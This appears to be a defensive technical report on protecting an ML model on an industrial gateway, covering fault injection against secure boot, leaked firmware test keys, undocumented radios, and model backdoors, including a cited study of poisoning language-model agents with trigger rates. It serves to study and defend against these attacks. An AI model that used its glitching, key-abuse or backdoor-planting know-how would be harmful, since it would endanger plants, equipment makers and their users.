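| A, original | (2, −1) | 1 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| B, original | (1, 2) | −1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| First position: B × 2 | (2, 4) | −2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Second position: A × 3 | (6, −3) | 3 | 18 | 1 | 18 |

Both versions contribute 26 in total. An attacker who combines recordings from before and after the change mixes two different weights at each position, which weakens the correlation.

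The change hides a neuron's position and the size of its weights, but not their signs, their proportions (6 to −3 is the same as 2 to −1), or whether the neuron is on for a given input. It doesn't protect against adversarial inputs or model extraction through queries, because the model's outputs stay the same. An attacker who recovers one complete version has a model that works as well as the original.

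If the device changes the weights only at start-up, the plant can leave the gateway running and collect all its recordings from one version. Changing them before every prediction prevents this but takes more time and memory. Scaling can also push 8-bit weights past their maximum of 127. For example, tripling a weight of 50 gives 150. Reordering the weights without scaling them avoids that problem. Either change alters the model's hash, so attestation would have to cover the original model and the program that transforms it. Oesch and colleagues leave open whether the method adds any protection beyond masking and shuffling.

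### What one skipped check can do

Fault injection interferes with the calculation itself. Within each clock cycle, signals must pass through the chip's circuits and settle before a register stores the result. If the voltage drops briefly, the signals slow down, and the register may store an old or wrong value. The processor may then behave as if it had skipped an instruction. A badly timed clock pulse, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser can have the same effect.

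Secure boot checks the software's signature and stops if it is invalid. An attacker who makes the processor skip the jump to the stop routine can start unsigned software, even if the signature check has no programming error. Any key that the device releases to its start-up software is then exposed. A key on the maker's server has a second layer of protection, because measured boot may still record the unsigned software's hash, and the attacker must then disrupt or falsify that measurement too.

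A skipped instruction can also break the separation between TrustZone's secure and normal worlds. On a microcontroller, start-up code writes the limits of secure memory into the attribution unit. If the processor skips one of these writes, part of that memory may stay open to normal software. Later, when a normal program requests that the secure world copy data to an address, secure code has to check that address. If the processor skips the check, the secure world may copy secrets to where the attacker can read them.

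Two well-known attacks caused such faults through software alone. CLKSCREW (2017) used a phone processor's power management to break TrustZone, and Plundervolt (2019) lowered the voltage of Intel processors to disturb SGX enclaves. Intel responded by letting firmware lock the voltage control. Oesch and colleagues treat both attacks as historical results on particular products, but the attacks are still a reason to check that Linux on a gateway can't set voltages or clock speeds outside the safe range.

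### Glitches on chips for embedded devices

Chip makers have tried to stop simple glitches by storing important settings twice and comparing the copies, so that one fault is no longer enough. Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi tested this protection on four microcontrollers with TrustZone-M in *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (2023). Their tool, µ-Glitch, produces several precisely timed voltage drops in a row. Four drops with 1,000 possible timings each would give a trillion combinations, but tuning the drops separately avoids searching them all. The tool took about a day on average to produce four successful faults in a row.

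Larger chips have had similar problems. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's Tegra X2, the processor in Jetson TX2 modules. Fuses in finished products disable the chip's boot loader for factory testing, but a voltage glitch switched it back on. The researchers could then run code with the highest privileges and extract keys for later start-up stages.

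In January 2025, Raspberry Pi published the results of a public challenge to extract a secret from its RP2350 microcontroller, which combines TrustZone-M, signed start-up and glitch detectors. Several entrants succeeded. Aedan Cullen briefly cut the power to the memory that holds the chip's permanent settings, which made the chip misread them and allow debug access that the correct settings would have blocked. Another entrant used a laser to get past the signature check, which requires laboratory equipment. Raspberry Pi has since revised the chip, but a software update can't replace the older version in a gateway.

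### Sensors, secure elements and tamper response

Voltage and clock sensors can reset a chip when they detect a glitch. They have to respond to disturbances lasting billionths of a second but ignore the ordinary electrical noise of a plant. The RP2350 results show that a detector can miss an attack on a part of the chip it doesn't monitor. Software can help by repeating important checks after random delays, so that the attacker has to disrupt several checks at unpredictable times. Neither measure stops an attacker from passively recording the chip's power use or emissions.

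A secure element is a separate chip that stores keys and signs messages, with built-in defences against both kinds of attack. It suits the gateway's identity key but is far too small and slow to run most models, so the main processor still has to read the weights and leaks as before. Secure elements can also fail. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche recovered a signing key from the emissions of a widely used Infineon chip. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level certifications.

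A tamper response erases the keys when a sensor detects an open case or an abnormal voltage. It works against someone who has to remove the heat sink, as in BarraCUDA, but only while the sensor has power. Without a backup battery, a plant could unplug the gateway before opening it. The battery may run down well before the plant retires the gateway.

An intruder could trigger the erasure on purpose to stop the predictions, and a technician could trigger it by accident by opening the wrong cover during maintenance. If the same gateway also controlled the compressor, the erasure could stop production, which is another reason to keep the controls on a separate PLC. The maker should limit the erasure to the model key, have the gateway send the control room an alarm, and agree with the plant in advance on how to restore the key.

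## What if the device, firmware or model was compromised before delivery?

A tamper sensor can't react to a change made before the gateway left the factory. If the firmware already contains a hidden account when the compressor maker receives the gateway, the supply-chain attacker doesn't have to open the case, measure the chip or break into the TEE.

Attestation doesn't detect malicious code in software the maker has approved, because it only compares the hash of what a gateway has loaded with reference values, the hashes of approved software. Suppose the maker approves version 5 of its gateway software. If an intruder changes one byte of it on a gateway in the plant, the hash no longer matches and the key server withholds the model key. But if the intruder changes the source code before the maker builds version 5, the maker hashes and signs the altered program. Every gateway running it then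 reports the expected hash, and the server sends the key to all of them.

### From the update server back to the chip factory

| Supplier | What a malicious or careless supplier could do | Would attestation notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Update server | Send an altered file, resend an old version, withhold a fix | Yes for an altered file; for an old version, only after the maker removes its hash from the approved list |
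| Model trainer | Plant a trigger that makes the model report a failing valve as healthy | No, if the maker approved the model |
| Integrator | Add a maintenance account, leave default passwords | Only if the measurements cover settings and the maker recorded the reference values before the change |
| Firmware vendor | Build a hidden account into signed firmware, ship a test key | No, if the reference values come from that firmware |
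| Board maker | Add a cellular modem, leave a debug port open | Usually not, because the measurements cover software and not the parts on the board |
| Chip maker | Add a hidden function, use a weak key in the root of trust | No, because every other check relies on the chip |

The compressor maker gets its reference values from suppliers or from a gateway it trusts, so firmware that was malicious from the start becomes the standard for the whole fleet.

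A chip maker's carelessness can do as much damage as deliberate tampering. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes how Google's security team found that AMD processors used an example key from a NIST publication to check updates to their microcode, the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out its instructions. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore forge an update and change what the instructions do. AMD's first notice mentioned only EPYC server processors, and a later one added the Ryzen family. On a processor with forged microcode, the model program could have the correct hash and still calculate the wrong result.

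### Test keys in finished products

Secure boot on industrial PCs depends on a master key called the Platform Key. Whoever holds its private half can change the firmware's list of accepted certificates and its deny list. The firmware supplier AMI gave manufacturers test versions of this key and expected them to substitute their own before selling devices, but many didn't.

*PKfail* (2024), by the firmware security company Binarly, reports 22 such keys in almost 900 devices, even though the certificates carried warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST". More than 10 percent of the firmware images that Binarly scanned contained one of these keys, as did 8 percent of the images from the previous four years. The earliest affected image dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024.

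A test key does little harm while its private half stays secret. Someone who probably worked for a contract manufacturer had posted the private half of one on the public code-sharing site GitHub, in an encrypted file with a four-character password. An attacker with that key and administrator access to an affected computer could approve their own program to run before the operating system starts. Binarly demonstrated this on fully updated Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux.

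Measured boot would have recorded the new certificate and the new program, so a verifier that checked those entries would have detected the attack. It would not have flagged the test key, because the key was already there when the maker recorded its reference values. The start-up log also contains the test key's certificate, including its warning, but a verifier that only compares hashes doesn't read that text.

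The number of affected devices fell sharply after the disclosure, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found none among that year's new products. *PKfail* (2024), a set of conference slides on the same flaw, reports untrusted keys on cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines. It also reports 61 firmware images with test keys from another supplier, Insyde. Owners can usually repair an affected device. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, recommends updating the firmware and points to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the Platform Key.

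Leaks of Intel Boot Guard keys are harder to repair because the manufacturer fuses a hash of the key information into the hardware. Boot Guard checks the firmware before secure boot begins. According to Matrosov and Pagani, a 2022 leak exposed five private Boot Guard keys, and a 2023 ransomware attack on MSI exposed four more, which affected 116 MSI devices. In 2025, two keys were found in a firmware update for Clevo computers, and the researchers found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that relied on them. An attacker with one of these keys can sign replacement firmware. If that firmware also takes the device's first measurement, it can record approved hashes for whatever it loads next.

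Manufacturers don't always agree that a test key is a problem. Binarly found one marked "DO NOT TRUST" in the remote management controllers of some Supermicro servers. Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked and that it guarded the key as well as its production keys. Binarly accepted that the key had not leaked, but not that it was guarded that well. When Binarly checked again, the key was still in the latest firmware.

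An attacker could also steal the compressor maker's own signing key and use it to sign a malicious update, which gateways would then accept. Attestation would still expose the update unless the attacker could also approve new reference values. The maker should therefore use separate keys for signing software and approving reference values, and keep them in different places.

### Undocumented radios in solar inverters

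An inverter converts direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid, and most have a connection for remote maintenance. In May 2025, a Reuters story that TechCentral republished cited two unnamed people who said US experts had found that some Chinese inverters contained communication devices not listed in the product documents. One of the two people also described undocumented cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Such a radio could give an outsider a way around the plant's firewall.

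The sources didn't name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. The US Department of Energy said that manufacturers often failed to document functions and that undocumented functions might not be malicious. The Chinese embassy accused critics of smearing China's infrastructure achievements. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, Schneier (2025) called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo".

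In August 2025, the US Federal Highway Administration advised operators of solar-powered roadside equipment to scan it for hidden radios, according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). The trade publication pv magazine quoted a complaint that the advisory didn't make clear which equipment was suspect.

The best public evidence comes from a Department of Energy report dated 20 January 2026. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) reports that the department's laboratories inspected about 30 inverters. Two communicated in ways that differed from their documentation, but the laboratories judged the differences unintentional and harmless. Documentation often lists only the features that the manufacturer has switched on. Groom, who also saw the report, quotes its finding of "no definitive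 evidence" that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions to the inverters.

Buyers therefore can't rely on documents to list every radio, but nobody has published evidence of a deliberate implant. The inspection doesn't rule one out, because the sample was small and the finding covers inverters, not batteries. A separate report of suspicious components in Danish energy equipment turned out to be unrelated to the American claims or the solar industry.

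US regulators acted on a broader concern. In July, the communications regulator's notice *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (FCC, 2026) barred new foreign-made inverters from receiving the approval they need. The notice cites dependence on foreign supply and the risk that foreign firms could switch inverters off remotely, which they could do through an ordinary, documented connection. In August, the FCC (2026) limited the rule to grid-connected inverters that have, or can accept, a part for wired or wireless remote communication. A waiver lets owners keep installing protective updates on inverters that already had approval. A week later, President Trump banned imports of inverters, transformers and other power equipment that could endanger the grid, according to Norman's *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks* (2026).

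Opponents of a ban argue in pv magazine's *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026) that attackers get in through the weakest point, and that an inverter's origin hardly matters once attackers control the site. The Polish attacks support this, since default passwords were enough to get in. But a password policy wouldn't stop a manufacturer from misusing its own maintenance connection.

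Neither attestation nor the plant's firewall would detect an extra cellular modem on the compressor's gateway. The maker could open a few gateways from each delivery and compare the boards with the design. The plant could check for unexpected radio signals, but this would miss a modem that stays silent until someone activates it.

### Models as supplied parts

Even if the compressor maker trains its own model, it still relies on outside software and sensor data, and often starts from a public model. The simplest attack uses the model's file format. Many models come as pickle files, a Python format that can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads the file. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that malicious pickle files have appeared on public model-sharing sites. On the gateway, those commands might run inside the TEE, with access to the weights and the plant's readings. The safetensors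 format avoids this by storing only numbers and their descriptions, but neither safetensors nor a file scanner protects against harmful behaviour in the weights.

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker has chosen. For the compressor, the trigger might be a certain pattern of three temperature readings, after which the model reports a worn valve as healthy. An attacker can create a backdoor at several points:

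- **In the training data.** In tests on language-model agents, *Malice in Agentland* (2025) needed only 100 poisoned examples, 2.5 percent of the data, for the trigger to work 97 percent of the time. With 80 examples, it worked about 1 percent of the time. The agents did their normal tasks as well as clean ones.
- **In the training software.** *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes compromised software that recognises poisoned examples by a faint hidden mark and strengthens their effect during training.
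- **In the finished weights.** According to *TrojanTO* (2025), an attacker needs only permission to change the file and a small amount of data. An employee could do this just before the maker signs the model.
- **Outside the model.** *DiffusionHijack* (2026) changes the output of image generators by tampering with their random-number software, while the weights stay identical to the official release. The gateway therefore has to measure the software libraries as well as the model.

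Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a backdoor in a model that detects voltage faults on a simulated electricity network. They planted it by poisoning between 10 and 40 percent of the training data. Accuracy on normal data fell from 87 to 84 percent, but the model tended to classify faults as normal when the trigger was present. The attacker must also alter live measurements to add the trigger, which makes this attack harder than one triggered by a physical object.

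### A backdoor in two industrial robots

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a physical object can trigger a backdoor in a model that controls a robot arm. The researchers used two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, with a model that turns camera images directly into movements. The model was trained on demonstrations in which people steered the arms through each task. The researchers altered five of these demonstrations, or 10 percent, by placing an ordinary workshop object in view of the camera and making the arm drop the item it was lifting.

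| Robot and task | Completed the task without the trigger | Carried out the attack with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting screws by colour | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, placing items on trays | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm, sorting screws by colour | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, placing items on trays | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A robot that drops a screw stays within its speed and force limits, so a conventional safety system would not stop it. The numbers are small, and the paper gives no success rates for a model trained only on clean demonstrations, but the results still show that a normal acceptance test could easily miss the backdoor.

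Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor. The attack still worked in three or four of five runs, and the robot never completed its task with the trigger present. With a filter that removes suspicious objects outside the work area from the image, the robot completed all five runs. The paper also reports one successful attack out of five with the filter, so the two figures presumably come from separate runs. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the filter reduced output from 32 to 29 task cycles in ten minutes. An attacker could avoid the filter by putting the trigger on the workpiece.

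### What each defence proves

Microsoft separates trust in the runtime from trust in the component. Attestation covers the runtime, which is the device and the software that will run the model. Provenance covers components such as the model file, recording where each came from and how it was built. Either the gateway or the model can be compromised while the other is sound, so the key server should require both kinds of evidence.

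Microsoft also treats the machine that builds the software or trains the model as a runtime whose state must be attested. The checks continue back through each build machine until they reach hardware that the verifier accepts. For the compressor model, the training server would sign a record of the hashes of the data, training code and finished weights, along with its attestation evidence.

| Defence | What it proves | What it can miss |
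|---|---|---|
| Signed model | Someone with the signing key approved this exact file | A file that was malicious when they signed it, or a stolen key |
| Provenance record | Which data, code and machine produced the file | Poisoned data that the record lists accurately |
| Bill of materials | Which components the supplier declares | Components that the supplier leaves out |
| Reproducible build | The given source code produces this program | Malicious source code |
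| Two-party signing | Two people or organisations approved the file | A flaw that both overlooked |
| Transparency log | The release appears on a list that everyone can inspect | A malicious release that nobody examines |
| Rollback protection | The version is not older than the allowed minimum | A malicious new version |

A signature check also has to be on and hard to bypass, which was not the case for the RTU560 controllers in Poland. Even then, a genuine signature doesn't mean a program is safe. In 2025, Binarly found that a start-up program signed by Microsoft had a memory flaw that let attackers bypass secure boot on any device that trusted Microsoft's certificate.

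In a reproducible build, two parties compile the same source code on separate machines and compare the hashes. If one machine secretly adds something, the hashes differ. This is harder with model training, because processors round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. For example, if a processor keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds down to 100 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Such differences can grow over millions of steps. The maker can more easily reproduce the last stage, which converts the trained weights into the 8-bit file for the gateway.

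Requiring both the maker and the plant to sign each update would suit the compressor well. The maker could no longer change the sealed program without the plant's knowledge, and a thief would need both keys to sign an update. But the plant could refuse an update, including one that fixed a security flaw.

A transparency log links each entry to the earlier ones with hashes, much as a TPM register does, so nobody can remove an entry without detection. If gateways accept only releases in the log, the maker can't send one plant a special version without leaving a public trace. The log can contain just the hash of the model, which keeps the weights secret.

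Rollback protection requires storing a minimum version number where it can only increase, such as in fuses on the chip. Once the minimum is 7, the gateway rejects firmware version 6 even though its signature is still valid. The maker should raise the minimum only after version 7 has run reliably, because the plant can't return to version 6 afterwards. The model needs a minimum version too, or an attacker could reinstall an older one with a known weakness.

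None of these defences detects a backdoor that entered through the normal release process. Oesch and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests are the main way to find one. The plant can regularly send the model inputs with known answers, which they call canaries, but these are unlikely to include the trigger. If a trigger consists of three readings with 1,000 possible values each, there are a billion combinations, and a million random tests have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including the trigger. A compromised device may also detect the test inputs and return the correct answers.

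The plant can limit the damage without finding the trigger by keeping ordinary alarms on valve temperature and vibration. These can still go off when the model wrongly reports "healthy".

### One captured gateway and the rest of the fleet

A separate key for each gateway limits the damage when an attacker extracts one, and lets the compressor maker block a single stolen device. Firmware manufacturers differ widely in how many keys they use. Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 Platform Keys in Lenovo firmware from 2021 to 2024 and six in Acer's. Fewer keys are easier to guard, but each leaked key then affects more devices.

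Giving each gateway its own key doesn't protect the model if every gateway runs the same weights, because an attacker only has to extract the weights from one. The attacker can also use those weights to develop misleading sensor readings that work at every other plant.

Giving each gateway a slightly different model might reduce that risk. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VeilNN, which adds neurons, changes weights, and splits or merges layers differently for each device. The paper tests it on image classifiers by creating adversarial images against one model and trying them on others. Images made with the original model fooled the altered models 80 percent of the time, while images made with one device's altered model fooled those on other devices 46 percent of the time. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 3 percent on average.

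Retraining the model separately for each device also helped, but somewhat less. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist manipulated inputs, gave no protection when the attacker had an identical copy. VeilNN is an improvement, but an attack that works almost half the time is still a serious threat. The maker would also have to guard the original model especially well.

Oesch and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as an attacker captures more devices, and want researchers to measure this. The VeilNN tests used one captured copy at a time, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to machine data. The maker would also need to validate every version and keep a separate hash for each. A shared software flaw would still expose the whole fleet, no matter how much the models differed.

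Another approach ties the model to a secret key in the device, so a copy doesn't work properly elsewhere. Researchers have attacked one such scheme, HPNN, by using the locked model's weights and outputs to recover information about the key without reading it from the device.

If someone steals the model, a watermark can help the maker prove ownership. A watermark is either a hidden mark in the weights or a set of secret inputs to which the model gives unusual answers. The secret inputs work as a harmless backdoor, so a plant that found it might reasonably suspect a malicious one. A watermark shared by all gateways identifies only the maker, while a fingerprint differs on each gateway and can show which one the stolen copy came from.

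Thieves can weaken a fingerprint by comparing copies of the model. Suppose each fingerprint has 20 marks with two possible settings each, enough to distinguish about a million devices. Two random copies differ in about ten marks, which the thieves can find and scramble. About one device in 1,024 matches the remaining ten by chance, so a fleet of 5,000 would contain about five innocent gateways that match. Longer fingerprints help, but thieves with ten copies could find and scramble all but about one mark in 512. They may also remove the marks by fine-tuning the model or training an imitation of it. The marks also don't help identify a thief who uses the model privately.

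## Which protections do industrial rules require, and can a plant maintain them?

A plant can't inspect every chip, firmware file and model it buys, so it usually relies on a certificate or on the supplier's legal duties. For industrial gateways, the main standard is IEC 62443-4-2 and the main new law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Neither requires a TEE, and both protect the plant more than a model's owner. Someone also has to maintain the required protections for the 10 to 20 years that a gateway may stay in service.

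### Four levels of attacker

IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems. Part 4-2 lists the security functions a single component needs and sorts them into four levels by the kind of attacker they should resist. ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024), a white paper from a certification programme for the standard, counts the requirements at each level.

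| Level | Attacker | Requirements in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; only casual or accidental misuse | 50 |
| 2 | Few resources, generic skills, low motivation | 93 |
| 3 | Moderate resources and motivation, knowledge of industrial control systems | 116 |
| 4 | Extended resources, high motivation | 122 |

The totals include separate versions of some requirements for different kinds of device, so no single product has to meet them all.

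According to Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, the plant's owner assesses the risks, sets a target security level and then looks for components that can meet it. This works well when the owner is the party to protect. But the compressor maker's suspected attacker is the owner, who has no reason to choose a level that protects the maker's model weights from the plant.

The levels also describe attackers by their means, not their access. The low resources assumed at level 2 are enough to reset a separate TPM, but the attacker also needs some knowledge of hardware and physical possession of the gateway. The maker therefore can't tell from a level 2 certificate whether the device resists this attack.

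### What each level adds

The table shows the 2019 edition's requirements that matter most for a gateway with a model on it.

| Area | Level 1 | Added at level 2 | Added at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Check software for changes | Verify that it comes from the supplier | Nothing |
| Updates | Device accepts updates | Verify origin and integrity before installation | Nothing |
| Roots of trust | Nothing | Protect the supplier's and the plant owner's | Nothing |
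| Tampering | Nothing | Resist and detect it | Send an automatic notification |
| Debug ports | Nothing | Prevent unauthorised use | Monitor and log attempts |
| Passwords and keys for logging in | Protect them | Nothing | Protect them with hardware |
| Erasing secrets | Nothing | Erase stored secrets when the device leaves service | Clear shared memory and verify the erasure |

Level 1 is weak against deliberate attacks because its start-up check can rely on a simple checksum, which an attacker can recalculate after changing the software. ISASecure therefore recommends level 2 as the minimum. It has an interest in promoting more demanding certificates, but the Polish attack supports its argument, since a level 1 device may install firmware without checking who made it. ISASecure's *Learn How to Protect Your Systems with ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2* says many industrial control systems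 meet only level 1.

Level 4 adds six requirements. They cover password lifetimes for programs and devices, approval of critical actions by two people, a protected time source, proof of which user, program or device took an action, security tests during normal operation, and logs on write-once media. None of them makes the hardware harder to open, probe or glitch, so a buyer who chooses a level 4 gateway to protect model weights from an attacker with laboratory equipment may get no added protection.

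No security level in IEC 62443-4-2 requires a TEE. The closest requirement is at level 3, where login secrets must be protected by hardware. A draft European amendment, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), lists TEEs as one way to meet it, alongside secure elements and TPMs. A gateway could therefore meet this requirement by keeping its login keys in a TPM, even if its model's weights were in ordinary memory.

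At level 2, the draft's confidentiality requirement covers sensitive information while a device is processing it, but the draft accepts access control as protection, and the plant's administrator decides who has access. The draft defines sensitive information by legal duties and by the effect on security. It is debatable whether this definition includes a model's weights, because a stolen model can cost its owner a great deal without making the plant less secure.

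The draft's examples of tamper resistance include locks, security screws and hardened enclosures, and its examples of tamper evidence include seals and tape. These would deter a passer-by and might reveal a thief's visit, but they would hardly delay a plant operator who has the gateway for years. The draft also allows a device's surroundings to provide some of the protections it lacks. The compressor maker would then again be relying on the plant to protect the hardware from tampering by the plant itself.

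Neither the 2019 edition nor the draft requires application partitioning (keeping programs apart) for individual components. The standards family requires it only for whole systems. The plant and its integrator must therefore decide how to separate the model, the protocol converter and the energy tracker.

At level 2, the device must let the plant install its own root of trust, so that the plant can approve its own programs. In a gateway with several owners, the maker has to ensure that this root can't also approve a replacement for the program that loads the model.

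### A level 2 gateway with an NPU

On 4 November 2026, Advantech announced that its AFE-E630 gateway had passed a level 2 assessment by the testing company DEKRA. The announcement, published by e-works as *研华基于瑞芯微RK3568边缘系统通过DEKRA德凯IEC 62443-4-2 SL2安全验证 强化储能与工业边缘网络安全防护*, lists energy storage, microgrid control and AI inference among the gateway's uses. The device runs Debian Linux on a Rockchip RK3568J processor. According to Advantech's *AFE-E630* product page, it has four Arm cores and a small NPU that performs up to a trillion operations per second, so it closely resembles the compressor maker's gateway.

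DEKRA used the 2019 edition and assessed the gateway as a host device, the category for general-purpose computers, rather than an embedded device. The two categories have equivalent requirements for start-up, updates, tampering and roots of trust at the same levels. A supplier can't meet all of these requirements in software. The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), which develops Linux for industrial use, marks tamper resistance and protection of the supplier's root of trust as needing hardware.

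Level 2 doesn't require multi-factor login, hardware protection for login keys, or an automatic alert when someone opens the case. It doesn't specifically address the NPU's memory, encryption of external memory, or power measurements. The Arm cores support TrustZone, but Advantech's announcement doesn't mention a TEE. The compressor maker would have to ask whether it can install its own code in the secure world and whether the NPU can use protected memory.

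Advantech says that system builders can reuse DEKRA's results instead of repeating tests. That is reasonable for the hardware and operating system Advantech supplies, but the assessment doesn't cover models, other firms' containers or maintenance accounts that an integrator adds later.

A certificate also describes what a device can do, but a plant can leave a function off, as the Polish farms did with secure update. A plant can also leave default passwords unchanged. The standard requires a device to recognise when someone changes these passwords at installation, but the draft's guidance treats an instruction in the manual as one way to encourage the change.

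### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers. If the compressor maker buys a gateway and sells it under its own name, the compressor maker counts as the gateway's manufacturer under the Act.

The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report on a flaw within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or on an incident within a month of the fuller notification. The duty also covers products sold before the law took effect.

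Under the law, a flaw counts as exploited only if someone used it "without permission of the system owner". If the plant owns the gateway and uses a flaw to extract the maker's weights, it has its own permission. On a plain reading, the maker would not have to report that theft, although it would have to report the same attack by an outsider.

The main duties of the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. From then on, a gateway must have no known exploitable flaws when it is placed on the market, and its default settings must be secure. It must also protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, limit the interfaces open to attack and accept security updates. The manufacturer must keep a bill of materials for the product's software. The manufacturer chooses technical protections based on a risk assessment, and the Act doesn't require a TEE.

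The main duties don't apply to gateways sold before that date unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Many gateways now being installed in plants will therefore be subject only to the reporting duty for as long as they are in use.

The law places hypervisors and container runtimes in the higher class of "important" products, which face stricter checks than most. Their manufacturers need an outside assessment or a suitable certificate and can't just declare conformity themselves.

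These dates come from the regulation as adopted in 2024, so a manufacturer should check the current consolidated text for amendments. The technical standards are also unfinished. CENELEC sent its draft amendment out for comment in February 2026 so that the European Commission could later cite the finished version under the law. Manufacturers that follow a cited standard can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. Advantech's assessment is useful preparation, but the draft changes some requirements and adds a full evaluation method, so a pass under the 2019 edition doesn't establish compliance with the amended standard.

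### Electricity rules in North America

The NERC CIP standards bind operators of the bulk electricity system, not equipment manufacturers. They do not cover the compressor's gateway in a chemical plant, but they could cover the same gateway at a large power station.

For systems in the medium and high impact categories, operators must evaluate new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have 35 days to install an applicable patch or write a plan to reduce the risk without it. Engineers who connect to these systems remotely over a network must go through an intermediate system and use multi-factor authentication, which the VPNs at the Polish farms did not require.

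NERC's original definitions treat each asset as a physical device, which makes a gateway with several virtual machines hard to classify. Revised standards that NERC's board adopted in 2024 define virtual machines as separate assets and add a category for the hardware and hypervisor they share. An operator should check which version applies before it runs a vendor's model and a control program on the same machine.

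### What the agencies ask of AI in plants

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners is not legally binding, but it deals directly with AI in OT. It mainly covers the risks that a model will give wrong answers or that operators will rely on it too much.

The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety. If a system only makes recommendations, an operator can put each one through the plant's existing process for approving changes. The agencies are more cautious about models that act on equipment, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

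Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. The plant should decide in advance when to stop using the model, such as when its accuracy falls below a set minimum. Its safety and incident plans should describe how to bypass or replace the model, and staff should practise working without it so they don't lose the skill.

The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network and give outsiders no permanent access. The compressor's gateway can follow this advice if it opens every connection itself, both to send its daily summary and to request a model key. The integrator's permanent maintenance login goes against this advice, but the plant could instead open that connection for an agreed session and close it afterwards.

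From vendors, operators should demand:

- a bill of materials that also shows where the AI models come from and where they run
- a warning if the vendor learns that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- control over when AI features are on or off

The agencies list encryption, access control, network segmentation and intrusion detection among the controls for AI systems, but they don't ask for TEEs or other hardware isolation. This omission fits their focus on safety and continued operation. A model owner has to negotiate its own protections in the contract.

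### Patches between planned shutdowns

If a plant updates its gateways only during planned shutdowns every two years, a flaw that becomes public a month after one shutdown stays unpatched for 23 months. According to CENELEC's draft, any update can interrupt a device or have unintended effects. At level 2, the draft would allow a manufacturer to choose among automatic downloads, notices of available updates, and installation on request or on a schedule.

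The example gateway can install updates without waiting for a shutdown, because the compressor runs without the gateway's predictions. It can keep two copies of its software, install the update in the inactive one and restart. If the new version fails, the gateway returns to the old one. The maker must keep the old version's hashes on its approved list until the new version has proved reliable. Otherwise, a gateway that returned to the old version couldn't get its model key.

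A plant can't patch a gateway as freely when the gateway also runs a control task. It may have to block the vulnerable interface at a firewall until it can install the patch.

### Certificates that expire first

Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key, especially on devices that can't check for revoked certificates. CENELEC warns that short-lived certificates can also cause significant operational problems in control systems.

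Over 15 years, a gateway with 90-day certificates needs about 61 renewals, and a fleet of 500 needs about 30,000. If one renewal in a thousand fails, about 30 gateways will lose their connection. Longer-lived certificates only postpone the problem, as happened with Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates.

A dead clock battery can have the same effect. If a gateway's clock resets to the year 2000 when it restarts, the gateway will reject a valid certificate because the start date appears to be in the future. It may then be unable to correct its clock if the connection to the time server also needs a certificate.

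The maker should keep a list of every certificate on the gateway, including those used to sign updates, with each one's expiry date and the person responsible for replacing it. The gateway should start trying to renew each certificate well before it expires and warn the control room if renewal fails. It also needs to accept new certificates from a technician on site.

### Flaws without a fix

Some flaws are in permanent start-up code or in the memory encryption itself, as with EPYC Milan and TEE.fail. Patching does not help with these flaws. The compressor maker can replace the hardware, stop sending models to it, or accept the risk.

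Replacing gateways is expensive. If a new gateway and its installation cost €3,000, replacing 500 costs €1.5 million. That may be worth paying to protect a model that took years to develop, but only if the new gateway is better and the attack is practical for those customers.

Stopping the model immediately would penalize customers for a flaw they didn't cause. As a compromise, the maker could leave the current model on the affected gateways and send new versions only to hardware without the flaw. If a plant has already copied the current model, withdrawing it wouldn't make it secret again. The old model will gradually lose value as the maker improves the new one, but it may also become less accurate as the compressor ages or the plant changes how it runs.

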